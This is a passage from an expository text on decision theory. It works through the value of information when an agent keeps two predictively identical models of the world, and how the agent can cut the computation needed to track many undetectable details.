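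We can estimate the value of keeping both models. Suppose *p* is 0.05, so the agent stays at home by default. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that someone will find out before the launch date whether things persist beyond the horizon. If the agent learns that they do, it will launch and gain 900. Keeping both models is worth 0.01 × 0.05 × 900 = 0.45, so the agent should keep them if storing the distinction uses resources worth less than that elsewhere. The value peaks at 0.9 when *p* is 0.1, where the agent is indifferent between launching and staying at home. At *p* = 0.999999 it is only about 0.000001, because the discovery would almost certainly not change the agent's decision.

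A new argument could matter as much as a new instrument. If the agent came to doubt the language it had used to measure the two programs, it could revise *p*. It could not do so if it had merged the models at the midpoint and kept only the number 400.

Keeping every model can take a lot of computation. Thirty undetectable yes-or-no details produce about a billion combinations, each a separate model. The agent can avoid most of this computation. All the models make the same predictions, so it only has to calculate the predictions once. It can ignore any detail that doesn't affect its utility, or that changes every plan's utility by the same amount. If the remaining details contribute separately to its utility, it needs only one probability for each, at most thirty in all, for each plan that affects them. It needs to consider combinations only where one detail's effect on utility depends on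 another.

It can also delete invented details such as the demons, because anyone can invent them again. But like the temperature agent, it should keep its original utility function.
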